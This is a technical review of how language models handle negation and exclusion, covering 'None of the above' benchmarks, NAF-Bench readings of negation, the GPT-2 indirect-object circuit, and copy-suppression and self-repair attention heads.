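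When "None of the above" was the correct answer, models' scores fell by under a fifth in college mathematics and by around half or more in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model calculates the answer first and then finds that it is not among the options. In business ethics, it has to judge each option on its merits, and the best of the wrong options can seem good enough. In one classroom study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average scores also fell when "None of the above" was correct, from 61% to 42%, a drop of about a third.

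The substitution may also produce faulty questions. If the correct answer was only the best of four, removing it can leave another defensible answer. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out unsuitable questions, but its judgments matched a human's on only 72% of a sample. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a clinician checked 100 medical questions after the same kind of substitution, and only 68 went into the test. Some answers marked wrong are therefore probably not errors, especially outside mathematics.

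Models differ widely on this task. *None of the Others* (2025) found that accuracy dropped by 10% to 92.5% when the correct answer was "None of the other answers", and some models scored below chance. It attributes the largest drops to memorized answers and to models having learned that such options are rarely correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on the original questions, but on the changed ones it scored well below o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length.

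Training can change how often a model chooses "None of the above." Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of good and bad answers to questions with that option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model choosing the option more often, but average accuracy across the two cases still rose by about 10 points.

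### Four readings of "not" in NAF-Bench

Exam questions mix elimination with factual knowledge. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, remove the factual part with NAF-Bench, a test built from artificial systems of rules. NAF stands for "negation as failure", the convention in some programming languages that "not f" holds when there is no way to establish f. The convention becomes ambiguous when rules refer to one another in a loop:

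- e if not f
- f if not e

Two solutions are consistent with these rules. If e is true and f is false, the first rule supports e and the second gives no reason to accept f. The reverse works equally well. Both cannot be true, because neither rule would then apply, and both cannot be false, because each rule would then make its conclusion true. In effect the loop supplies "e or f" without the second premise that a disjunctive syllogism needs. Whether e is true depends on the reading of "not":

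| Reading | Treatment of the loop | Is e true? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accept what is true in at least one consistent solution | Yes |
| Skeptical | Accept only what is true in every consistent solution | No |
| Well-founded | Leave undefined whatever has no basis outside the loop | Undefined |
| Procedural (SLDNF) | Try to prove f in order to reject it, which requires trying to prove e, and so on | The search never ends |

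NAF-Bench puts such loops inside larger sets of rules and uses logic programs to compute the correct answer under each reading. In the main test, each model had to answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or "cannot be determined" for 120 sets of rules, once under each reading and once with no reading specified.

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
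| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |

When o4-mini failed on the well-founded reading, it usually identified the loop as undefined but then treated "undefined" as "false" in the next rule. DeepSeek-R1 32B scored low on this reading partly because of the answer format. When the correct answer was "undefined", 80% of its written solutions reached that conclusion, but only 26% gave the matching option.

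Other scores overstate what the open models can do. The loop "b if not c; c if not d; d if not b" has no consistent solution. If b is true, then d is false, so c is true and b has no support. If b is false, then d is true, so c is false and b must be true. Because there are no solutions, b counts as true in all of them, and the skeptical answer is "yes". A model that follows the rules without noticing the loop also answers "yes". On 30 sets of rules with such loops, Qwen2.5-coder was right 23 times under the skeptical reading and 3 times under the credulous one, where the answer is "no". Llama 3 8B was right 25 times and 2 times, respectively.

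The perfect scores come from rule systems of one size. In a second test, Bao and colleagues shuffled the rules without changing their meaning. Claude Sonnet 5 still got 99.7% right and GPT-5.6 Sol 100%, while each of the three open models changed its answer in more than half the cases.

### Why do perfect scores and repeated answers coexist?

Claude Sonnet 5 followed every reading in NAF-Bench, yet it repeated the original answer to about 40% of the short negated questions from Yoon and colleagues. Written-out reasoning, explicit definitions or odd wording could each explain this gap, but a difference between models could not, because the same model took both tests. For OpenAI's models, a difference between models remains a possible explanation for any such gap, since NAF-Bench used GPT-5.6 Sol and Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna.

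Scores on NAF-Bench do depend on the model. On a separate public version of the test, the newer open model Gemma 4 31B scored between 78% and 100% on the four readings, compared with 60% to 74% for Qwen2.5-coder. The low scores in the main test are therefore weak evidence of how current open models perform.

**Written-out reasoning** is a plausible explanation. In NAF-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 typically worked through the loop rule by rule before choosing an option. Bao and colleagues tested a more structured version on the open models, using a prompt that required them to state the value of every item before answering. Accuracy on 44 sets of rules rose from 59% to 82% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 62% for Llama 3 8B. The gain for Llama disappears if unreadable answers count as wrong. The prompt also explained how to handle undefined items, so the improvement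 is not due to written steps alone. Writing out steps is also not always enough, since the models that Tam and colleagues tested did so and still missed "None of the above". A direct test would compare models' answers to the same questions with reasoning on and off, but Yoon and colleagues do not make this comparison.

**Explicit definitions** are the only factor that NAF-Bench itself varied for the strongest models. When the prompt specified no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on all 120 sets of rules. They answered "definitely yes" when the rules had at least one consistent solution and the conclusion was true in every such solution. When the conclusion was true in only some solutions, or there were no solutions, they answered "cannot be determined". For the loop above, they would leave e undetermined but accept anything that follows both from e and from f.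 This policy does not fully match any of the four readings, but it is coherent. The definitions specified which answer the researchers wanted, but the models could handle "not" consistently without them.

Small models may depend more on such help. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, found that models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters reasoned better when the prompt included the type of syllogism, a definition and an example. The prompt defined a disjunctive syllogism only as one that contains an "or" symbol, so the example may have helped more than the definition. A comparable test on short questions would explain in the prompt that "not" means the answer should be a different one of the same kind.

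Only indirect evidence supports **odd wording** as an explanation. "What is not the capital of Spain?" could be mistaken for a typing error or a request for agreement, but a rule such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true" is hard to misread that way. Small changes in wording do affect models' answers. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 five-option arithmetic questions whose last option was always correct. The model chose that option 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 17% when it was worded "Something else". Researchers could test the effect of wording on the short questions by asking for "a city other than the capital of Spain" and measuring how often the repetition remains.

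Reasoning and wording may also interact. *Large Decision Models* found that written reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks because it made models too literal. For example, they would not infer from "seemed tongue-tied" that someone couldn't speak. The same literalness would help on an odd negated question, because a model that reads "not" literally has to look for another city. If so, reasoning could reduce repetition by changing how a model interprets the question, without improving its ability to exclude an answer.

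The tasks also differ in what the model has to produce. In NAF-Bench, it chooses one of three verdicts, while a negated question requires it to withhold an answer it has just been able to give and supply another. This difficulty can arise without memorized facts. On questions about invented people, where the answer had to come from the supplied documents, Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated itself in 33% of cases.

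## How does a model pick "the other one"?

A model that rules out options in writing can refer back to each step. But to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with one name, it has to exclude John during a single run of the network. Researchers have traced how a few small models do this. The best-studied one excludes John mostly by directing attention away from "John" rather than by lowering its logit.

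### Anything that is not on the list

The general problem is to produce something that a list leaves out. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues call this the set complement task in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2026). The model reads a sequence with no repeated tokens, then must give equal probability to every vocabulary token missing from the sequence and none to the others. A tic-tac-toe player faces the same problem when working out which squares are free.

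Zsámboki and colleagues set the weights of a small model by hand so that it comes close to a perfect solution. The model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The head gives every input token the same weight, so its output is a plain average. For an input of *s* tokens, the logits are

*B*(last token) + (1/*s*) Σᵢ *D*(token *i*)

where *B* is what the last token contributes directly through the residual stream, and *D* is what each token contributes through the head. A constant *C* sets the strength of the head. With a vocabulary of four tokens and *C* = 1, the contributions to the four logits are:

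| Token | Direct contribution *B* | Contribution through the head *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | (−4, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (0, −4, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −4, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (4, 4, 4, 0) |

Suppose the input is (1, 2). The last token, 2, contributes (0, −1, 0, 0) directly. The head averages (−4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −4, 0, 0), which gives (−2, −2, 0, 0). Adding these contributions gives logits of (−2, −3, 0, 0), which softmax turns into about 46% each for tokens 3 and 4, 6% for token 1 and 2% for token 2.

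Tokens 1 to 3 each lower their own logit. Token 4 raises the other three logits instead, which has the same effect. The input (1, 4) gives the logits (1, 3, 3, 0), so tokens 2 and 3 each get a probability of 46%. This lets the model handle four tokens with residual vectors of three numbers. Zsámboki and colleagues prove that a model of this kind needs residual vectors of at least n − 1 numbers to handle n tokens. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and residual vectors of 768 numbers, so it could not solve the task exactly in this way for its whole vocabulary.

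The hand-built model gets less precise as the input grows. For (1, 2, 3) the logits are about (−1.33, −1.33, −2.33, 0). Token 4 is the only correct answer, but it gets 62% of the probability.

A theorem covers the general case. Call the margin the amount by which the logit of every missing token exceeds the logit of every token in the input. Take any one-layer model whose head weights all tokens equally, and suppose that it meets two conditions:

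- On inputs of one and two tokens, its margin is above *C* and all missing tokens have equal logits.
- After a single token, the gap between that token and any other is below 2*C*.

The model then also works on every longer input, but the guaranteed margin is only 2*C*/*s*, which is a fifth of *C* at ten tokens. The hand-built model doesn't meet the second condition, but its margin shrinks at the same rate, as 4*C*/*s* for four tokens.

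The cause is that attention weights sum to one. With a hundred input tokens, each gets a hundredth of the weight, so a token's contribution against itself is divided by the length of the input. A larger *C* makes up for this at any given length, but the margin still falls as the input grows. Zsámboki and colleagues propose rescaling the head's output to a standard size. The average of many different vectors tends to be shorter than they are, and rescaling restores some of the lost strength. In their experiments with nine tokens, models that used this step and had trained on inputs of three or more tokens could also handle longer inputs.

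### From the repeated name to the answer in GPT-2 small

Excluding John in this way would not be enough to complete the sentence about the drink, because every other token in the vocabulary would remain and "Mary" would have no advantage over "the" or "Susan". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, avoids this problem by copying a name from the text. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each and about 124 million parameters.

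Wang and colleagues worked backwards from its output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes directly to another. The replacement values came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They first looked for heads that directly changed the logits of the two names, then for heads that changed those heads, and so on. They call the resulting set of 26 heads a circuit, meaning the part of a network that carries out a particular task. In the order in which the model runs, it works like this:

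1. **Detecting the repeat.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads obtain the same information by a longer route. Earlier heads record at "went" that the previous word was "John", and at the second "John" the induction heads match this record and attend to "went".
2. **Moving the result to the end.** At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the information stored there. The S stands for the subject of the second clause, which is John.
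3. **Copying a name.** Also at "to", three name mover heads attend to names earlier in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. The vector from the S-inhibition heads lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary".

Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The circuit also includes eight backup heads and two negative name movers, a kind of suppression head that lowers the right name's logit.

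The 99.3% figure describes only the choice between the two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, so other words must often be likely too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) had GPT-2 small continue 300 such sentences and checked whether the right name came first. It did in 79.7% of them. When the object was "the keys", the rate was only 6.7%, compared with 92.5% for the other seven objects. The scoring counts any other word as a failure, including "the", which is a natural continuation of "John gave the keys to". The circuit explains which of the two names the model favors, but something else determines whether it writes a name at all.

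Wang and colleagues also tested whether their 26 heads were enough. When they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit still produced 87% of the logit difference. But switching off all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference. The circuit is therefore a good but incomplete account of normal operation. It also leaves out the MLPs. Switching off any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but switching off all of them together stopped the model from doing the task.

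### A position or a name?

The S-inhibition heads could pass on two kinds of information, either the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the second name in the sentence). Wang and colleagues separated the two by running the model on altered sentences and copying the outputs of these heads into its run on the original. Swapping the first two names reverses the position but leaves the repeated name the same. Replacing both names with unrelated ones removes the information about the name but keeps the position. The resulting logit differences between the right name and the repeated one were:

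| Name that the copied outputs mark as repeated | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the position intact and an unrelated name, 69% of the difference remains. With the right name and the wrong position, the model prefers "John". The six values fit a simple sum fairly well, with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

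logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here *position* is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and *name* is 1 for the repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. *Position* therefore has more than twice the weight of *name*.

The model seems to use a relative position, perhaps the distance between the two mentions of John. Adding words at the start of the sentence moved both mentions and left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57. Wang and colleagues could not say exactly how the model encodes this position.

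In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) later found the position encoded along a single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream, at the final word, after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. When they replaced only the value along that direction with the value from a sentence with the first two names in the opposite order, the model predicted the repeated name in 74.8% of cases.

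Such searches can mislead, as Makelov and colleagues show with the same model. They searched an MLP layer at about the same depth, and patching along the direction they found cut the logit difference by 47%, although replacing the MLP's whole activation did not reduce it. The search had created an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. The direction in the residual stream has better support. The researchers obtained another direction at the same point without the search, by calculating which change would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Patching along that direction still reversed 45.1% of the predictions.

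### Steering attention or lowering a logit

The hand-built model for the set complement task mostly excludes a token by lowering its logit. GPT-2 small mainly excludes "John" by changing where the name movers attend, so they boost "Mary" a lot and "John" only a little.

Two findings support this account. When Wang and colleagues replaced what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The name movers also copy names in general. The researchers used the vector at a name to calculate what each of these heads would write if it attended only to that name. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens the result most favored, compared with under 20% for an average head.

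The two methods fail differently. If a component that lowers the logit of "John" stops working, the logit returns to the level set by the rest of the model, but if the steering goes wrong, the heads that should promote "Mary" promote "John" instead. As the lower right value in the table shows, reversing both kinds of information makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

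Steering also requires both the excluded answer and the alternative to be in the text. The name movers can copy "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads can mark a position to avoid, because the prompt contains both "Mary" and "John". "What is not the capital of Spain?" contains no city, so there is no position to avoid and no alternative to copy. A model that answers this question correctly must rely at least partly on another mechanism.

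### The smallest network that can do it

A network trained only on this task needs far fewer than 26 heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models from scratch on a simplified version of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker at which the model must give the answer. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs. The models have no MLPs, and their residual vectors contain eight numbers.

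A model with one layer and one head narrowed the answer down to the two names in the input but gave each a probability of about 50%. Its head attended almost equally to both, so it copied both. With two heads in the same layer, and no more parameters in total, the model got every input right.

One of the two heads mainly raises the logits of both names, while the other mainly raises the logit of the right name and lowers that of the repeated one. For example, if the first head adds 1 to both logits and the second adds 1 to the right name's logit and subtracts 1 from the repeated name's, the totals are 2 and 0. The split was not exact in the trained model, since the second head raised the right name's logit somewhat more than it lowered the repeated name's.

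This solution lowers the logit of the repeated name directly, unlike the main route in GPT-2 small. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and its solution is closer to the larger model's. Where the second head attends depends on the first head. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's query, accuracy fell by about 100%. Models can therefore learn different mechanisms for the same task.

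Position was important here too. Without information about token order, a one-layer model with two heads reached only about 70% accuracy. However, every training batch contained all 60 possible inputs, so the perfect score does not show that the model could handle a new name or a longer sentence. Adhikari did not test the circuit on more varied sentences.

### The same heads in a larger model and a different task

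In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model in the family. They found all the same kinds of heads, so the circuit is not unique to GPT-2 small. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name in all 1,000 of their sentences.

One head instead attended only to the second mention of the repeated name and directly lowered that name's logit. It contributed more to the logit difference than any other head. GPT-2 Medium thus both steers attention away from "John" and lowers that name's logit.

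Merullo and colleagues then looked for the circuit in a task with three options. The prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects with their colors, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colors but was right only 49.6% of the time. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads.

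The main difference was in how the model guided the heads that copy the answer. In the name task, it used the repeated word to mark what to avoid, while in the color task, other heads used the repeated word, "pencil", to mark what to look for. The S-inhibition heads were also active in the color task, but they spread their attention over all the colors and made the result slightly worse.

The researchers therefore forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colors. They did the same with the head that lowers logits directly, which allows a comparison of the two methods on one task:

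| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The head that lowers logits directly | 78.1% |
| The three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The two methods worked about equally well alone and better together, and using both caused no new errors. As expected, the copying heads now attended less to the wrong colors. So the machinery that excludes one name can also exclude two colors. But the researchers had to specify which colors were wrong. The model's difficulty was working out what to exclude, and the experiment doesn't show that it can do that on its own.

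### Is this reasoning about "the other one"?

A person completing the sentence about the drink excludes John because he is the giver. The circuit responds to a simpler cue, a repeated name. In the standard sentences, the giver is always the only person named twice, so testing which cue matters requires sentences where that isn't true.

Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives her the drink, so that both names were repeated. A rule that removes every repeated name would then leave no name to choose. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in most cases, but it preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the standard sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

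Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used similar sentences and compared the full model with the 26-head circuit running alone. The figures are average logit differences between "Mary" and "John":

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

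When the prompt mentions Mary three times and John twice, a rule that removes the most frequent name would leave "John". The full model still ranks "Mary" above "John", though by a much smaller margin.

The circuit appears to do better alone than inside the model because of how the researchers isolated it. They kept only the connections that had mattered for the standard sentences. The heads that detect repeats could therefore receive information from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", so the circuit always excluded "John". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the two repeated names. Two others still attend mostly to the second "John", which may explain why the model usually gets the answer right. Nainani and colleagues found that the model uses all 26 heads for these sentences too, with extra connections from the repeated mentions of "Mary".

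Those two heads may not identify John as the giver. In all of these sentences, the giver is also the last person named before the blank, so a head that simply attended to the most recent name would give the same results. A fairer test would mention Mary between John and the verb, as in "John, who had waited for Mary, gave a drink to".

The standard sentences come in two versions, with either the giver or the recipient named first. GPT-2 small handles both, but *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences between its circuits for the two orders. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) describe some of these differences in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for every prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups,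 one for each order.

Both groups shared most of the heads, but one of the main name movers received very different information in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which is partly why the name mover attends to it. When the recipient's name comes first, this cue doesn't help, and the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure. So for some sentences, part of the method is closer to choosing the second name than to rejecting the repeated one. Another language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

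Order also matters when both names are repeated. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small did better when the recipient came first. They traced part of the effect to an early head that attends mainly to whichever name appears first.

With only two names, avoiding one has the same result as choosing the other. A task with three names would distinguish them. If one of three friends gives something away, two possible recipients remain. If the text also rules out one of those, a model that can reason about "the other one" should choose the remaining friend. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, mentions a version of the task with three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren but reports no results for it. The color task is the most similar, and GPT-2 Medium did not exclude the two wrong options in that task without help.

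Franco and colleagues also traced Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small. Its circuits grouped more by the wording of the sentence, such as whether it began with "While" or "Then", than by the order of the names. In mGPT, a larger multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by name order and then by language. The heads were largely the same across languages, but some of the information passed between them was specific to each language.

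The largest model traced was Gemma-2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. For a typical sentence, it used about as many components as GPT-2 small (87 compared with 85), but more connections between them (215 compared with 154). The automatic descriptions of its signals were also less reliable, passing a statistical check for only 31% of signals, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small. So there is good evidence that several small models choose between two names by routing attention, but much less evidence about what that routing represents in larger models.

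## What do suppression heads do?

The circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" includes two heads that lower the logit of the correct answer, "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that these heads lower the logits of whichever names they attend to. Replacing the heads' outputs with values from sentences about unrelated people widened the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". The test used to show that name movers copy names gave the opposite result for these heads. The name was among the five tokens they lowered most in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

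Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model "hedge". Training minimizes the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose a model chooses between two names and is right nine times out of ten. If it always gives its preferred name a probability of 99%, its average loss is 0.47. If it gives that name 90%, the loss is 0.33. A head that slightly lowers the probability of every favored name could therefore reduce the loss without changing which name ranks first.

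### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what one of these heads does in ordinary web text. The head is L10H7, meaning head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero. They describe its work on "All's fair in love and" in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", so the probability of "war" rises.

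In copy suppression, an attention head lowers the logit of a token that the model predicts and that already appears in the text. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the logit of "Adobe"; the correct next word is "passwords".

This also explains why L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary" even though copying the name is correct in this sentence. The name mover heads raise that logit, and "Mary" is already in the text, so L10H7 lowers it, as it does for "love". The reduction is too small to change the model's top prediction.

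To see how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of text positions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. They sampled those where switching the head off raised the loss, and 80% of the sample showed all three steps.

### Evidence from the weights

A head's weights determine what it writes for any token it attends to, so researchers can check the third step for the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten it lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "their".

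The weights also support the second step. McDougall and colleagues took the vector that represents a prediction of each token and calculated which token in the vocabulary the head would attend to most. In 95.7% of cases, that was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with the token's ordinary input representation. The head therefore seems to look for tokens that the model is predicting, not just for similar vectors. Similarity alone might have explained the first result, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits.

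The head often also suppresses related forms of a word. After "prisons", it may suppress "prison" even more than "prisons". This could help with exclusion, because otherwise another form of the rejected word could take its place.

To estimate how much of the head's work copy suppression accounts for, the researchers removed everything else. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the KL divergence *D*:

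effect preserved = 1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept) / *D*(head's direct effect switched off)

L10H7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% on parts of the test, so the figure is less distinctive than it seems. The result also depends on the measure. Copy suppression preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when every change was counted by its size, whether helpful or harmful.

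The head's output is better understood than its attention pattern. In a stricter test, the researchers calculated the head's attention only from how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% after they included related words and fitted an adjustment for each token.

### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why switching off all three name movers lowers the logit difference between the names by only 5%. With the name movers off, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the suppression heads push "Mary" down less. This makes up for part of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

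Backup name movers also contribute, but in a different way:

| Heads | Name movers on | Name movers off |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit | Attend to "Mary" less, so lower its logit less |
| Backup name movers | Attend little to "Mary" | Attend to "Mary" more and raise its logit |

Suppose that the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the suppression heads subtract 2. When the name movers are turned off, the suppression heads subtract only 0.5, which restores 1.5, and a backup head adds 1. The logit difference therefore drops by only 0.5, although the name movers had contributed 3. The suppression heads' share of the repair is 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues put the combined share of the two suppression heads, L10H7 and L11H10, at 39%. That figure applies only to the naming task.

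An ablation study can therefore seriously underestimate the effect of a component that promotes an answer, and it can also underestimate the effect of a suppression head. If L10H7 is ablated, "love" is still a strong prediction at L11H10, which then suppresses it more.

Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small and through mechanisms other than suppression heads. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports it in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, although randomly switching off parts of a network during training could encourage spare capacity. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to the rescaling of the residual stream before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's output can change the scale so that the remaining contributions have more effect on the logits. In one example from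 Pythia-160M, the head was in the last attention layer and no later component could respond to its removal, so the rescaling was the only possible source of repair.

### Is copy suppression a form of negation?

None of the three steps depends on an instruction. The prompts "Name the capital of France. Do not say Paris" and "Name the capital of France. Say Paris" both contain "Paris", and a model is likely to predict it after either one. A head like L10H7 should therefore lower the logit of "Paris" in both cases. This would help the model obey the first instruction and slightly hinder it from obeying the second, without the head representing either instruction. This is an inference from how the head works, not an experimental result.

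*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) tests this more directly in Llama-2-chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to answer truthfully in one word without saying a forbidden word, then gave an unfinished fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The forbidden word was either the right answer ("California"), a plausible wrong one ("Florida") or something unrelated ("floor"). Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one. The analysis covers only facts for which the prohibition had a strong effect.

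"Forbidden Facts" divided the 7B Llama 2 model into 1,057 components and copied their outputs from runs where the prompt forbade the right answer into runs where it forbade a wrong one. Copying the outputs of 35 components, 28 of them attention heads, was enough to reproduce the full suppression of the right answer. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word about 20% of their attention, compared with under 1% for the other heads, and they tended to lower the logits of tokens they attended to.

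Two findings fit copy suppression. First, the leading heads attended most to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, less when it was a plausible wrong one and least when it was unrelated, as expected if the heads respond to how strongly the model predicts the word. Second, suppression could affect a word that the prompt did not forbid. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the 7B model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. Describing the model as an assistant "from California" lowered this to 17.7%, and the wrong answer "San Francisco" came first. Restoring the outputs of the top three suppression heads brought "California" back to 59.9%, and also restoring four MLPs brought it to 94.3%. The same change to the prompt worked on the 13B model, but the researchers did not find a version that worked on the 70B model.

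The replacement answers also suggest that the model suppressed the forbidden word and its variants, then gave the next most likely answer. If its top candidates without the prohibition were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" usually produced "Tennis".

But every prompt in this experiment forbade some word, so the instruction may have activated these heads. A prompt that required the model to say "California" would help settle this. If the heads lowered "California" just as much, they would not be responding to the prohibition. The heads also varied a good deal. The twelfth most important one gave the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention. Wang, Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what directed any head's attention.

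Some evidence suggests that certain heads respond to the suppression instruction itself. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that tell a model to suppress a concept with prompts that only mention it. Average attention to the concept was slightly lower under the instruction, but some middle-layer heads attended to it more. The largest increase was about 7 percentage points, in one head of layer 14. Attention alone does not show whether these heads raised or lowered the concept's logit. Zhou and colleagues find that middle-layer attention only weakly suppresses a concept negated with "not".

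### Suppression in other models

Suppression heads also exist outside GPT-2 small, and in some models they help with the naming task. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) looked for the head that did most to favor the right name in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, this head attended to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered that name's logit. Replacing the head's output with an average reduced the logit difference by 1.59 to 2.66, but the models still preferred the right name in 78 to 99% of sentences.

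*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found heads with the same role in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The paper suggests that these heads help in Pythia, but hurt in GPT-2 small, because Pythia already predicts both names strongly before the heads act, and the heads then make the one that occurs more often less likely. If so, whether copy suppression helps depends on what the rest of the model has predicted. Merullo and colleagues showed that GPT-2 Medium also has a head that makes the repeated name less likely.

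Individual neurons in the MLPs can suppress words too. A neuron responds to certain directions in the residual stream and adds its own output vector in proportion to its response. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared these input and output directions in 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to add more of the direction they detected, while those in later layers tended more towards removing it ("depletion"). If a depletion neuron detects that the model is about to write "review", it makes "review" less likely.

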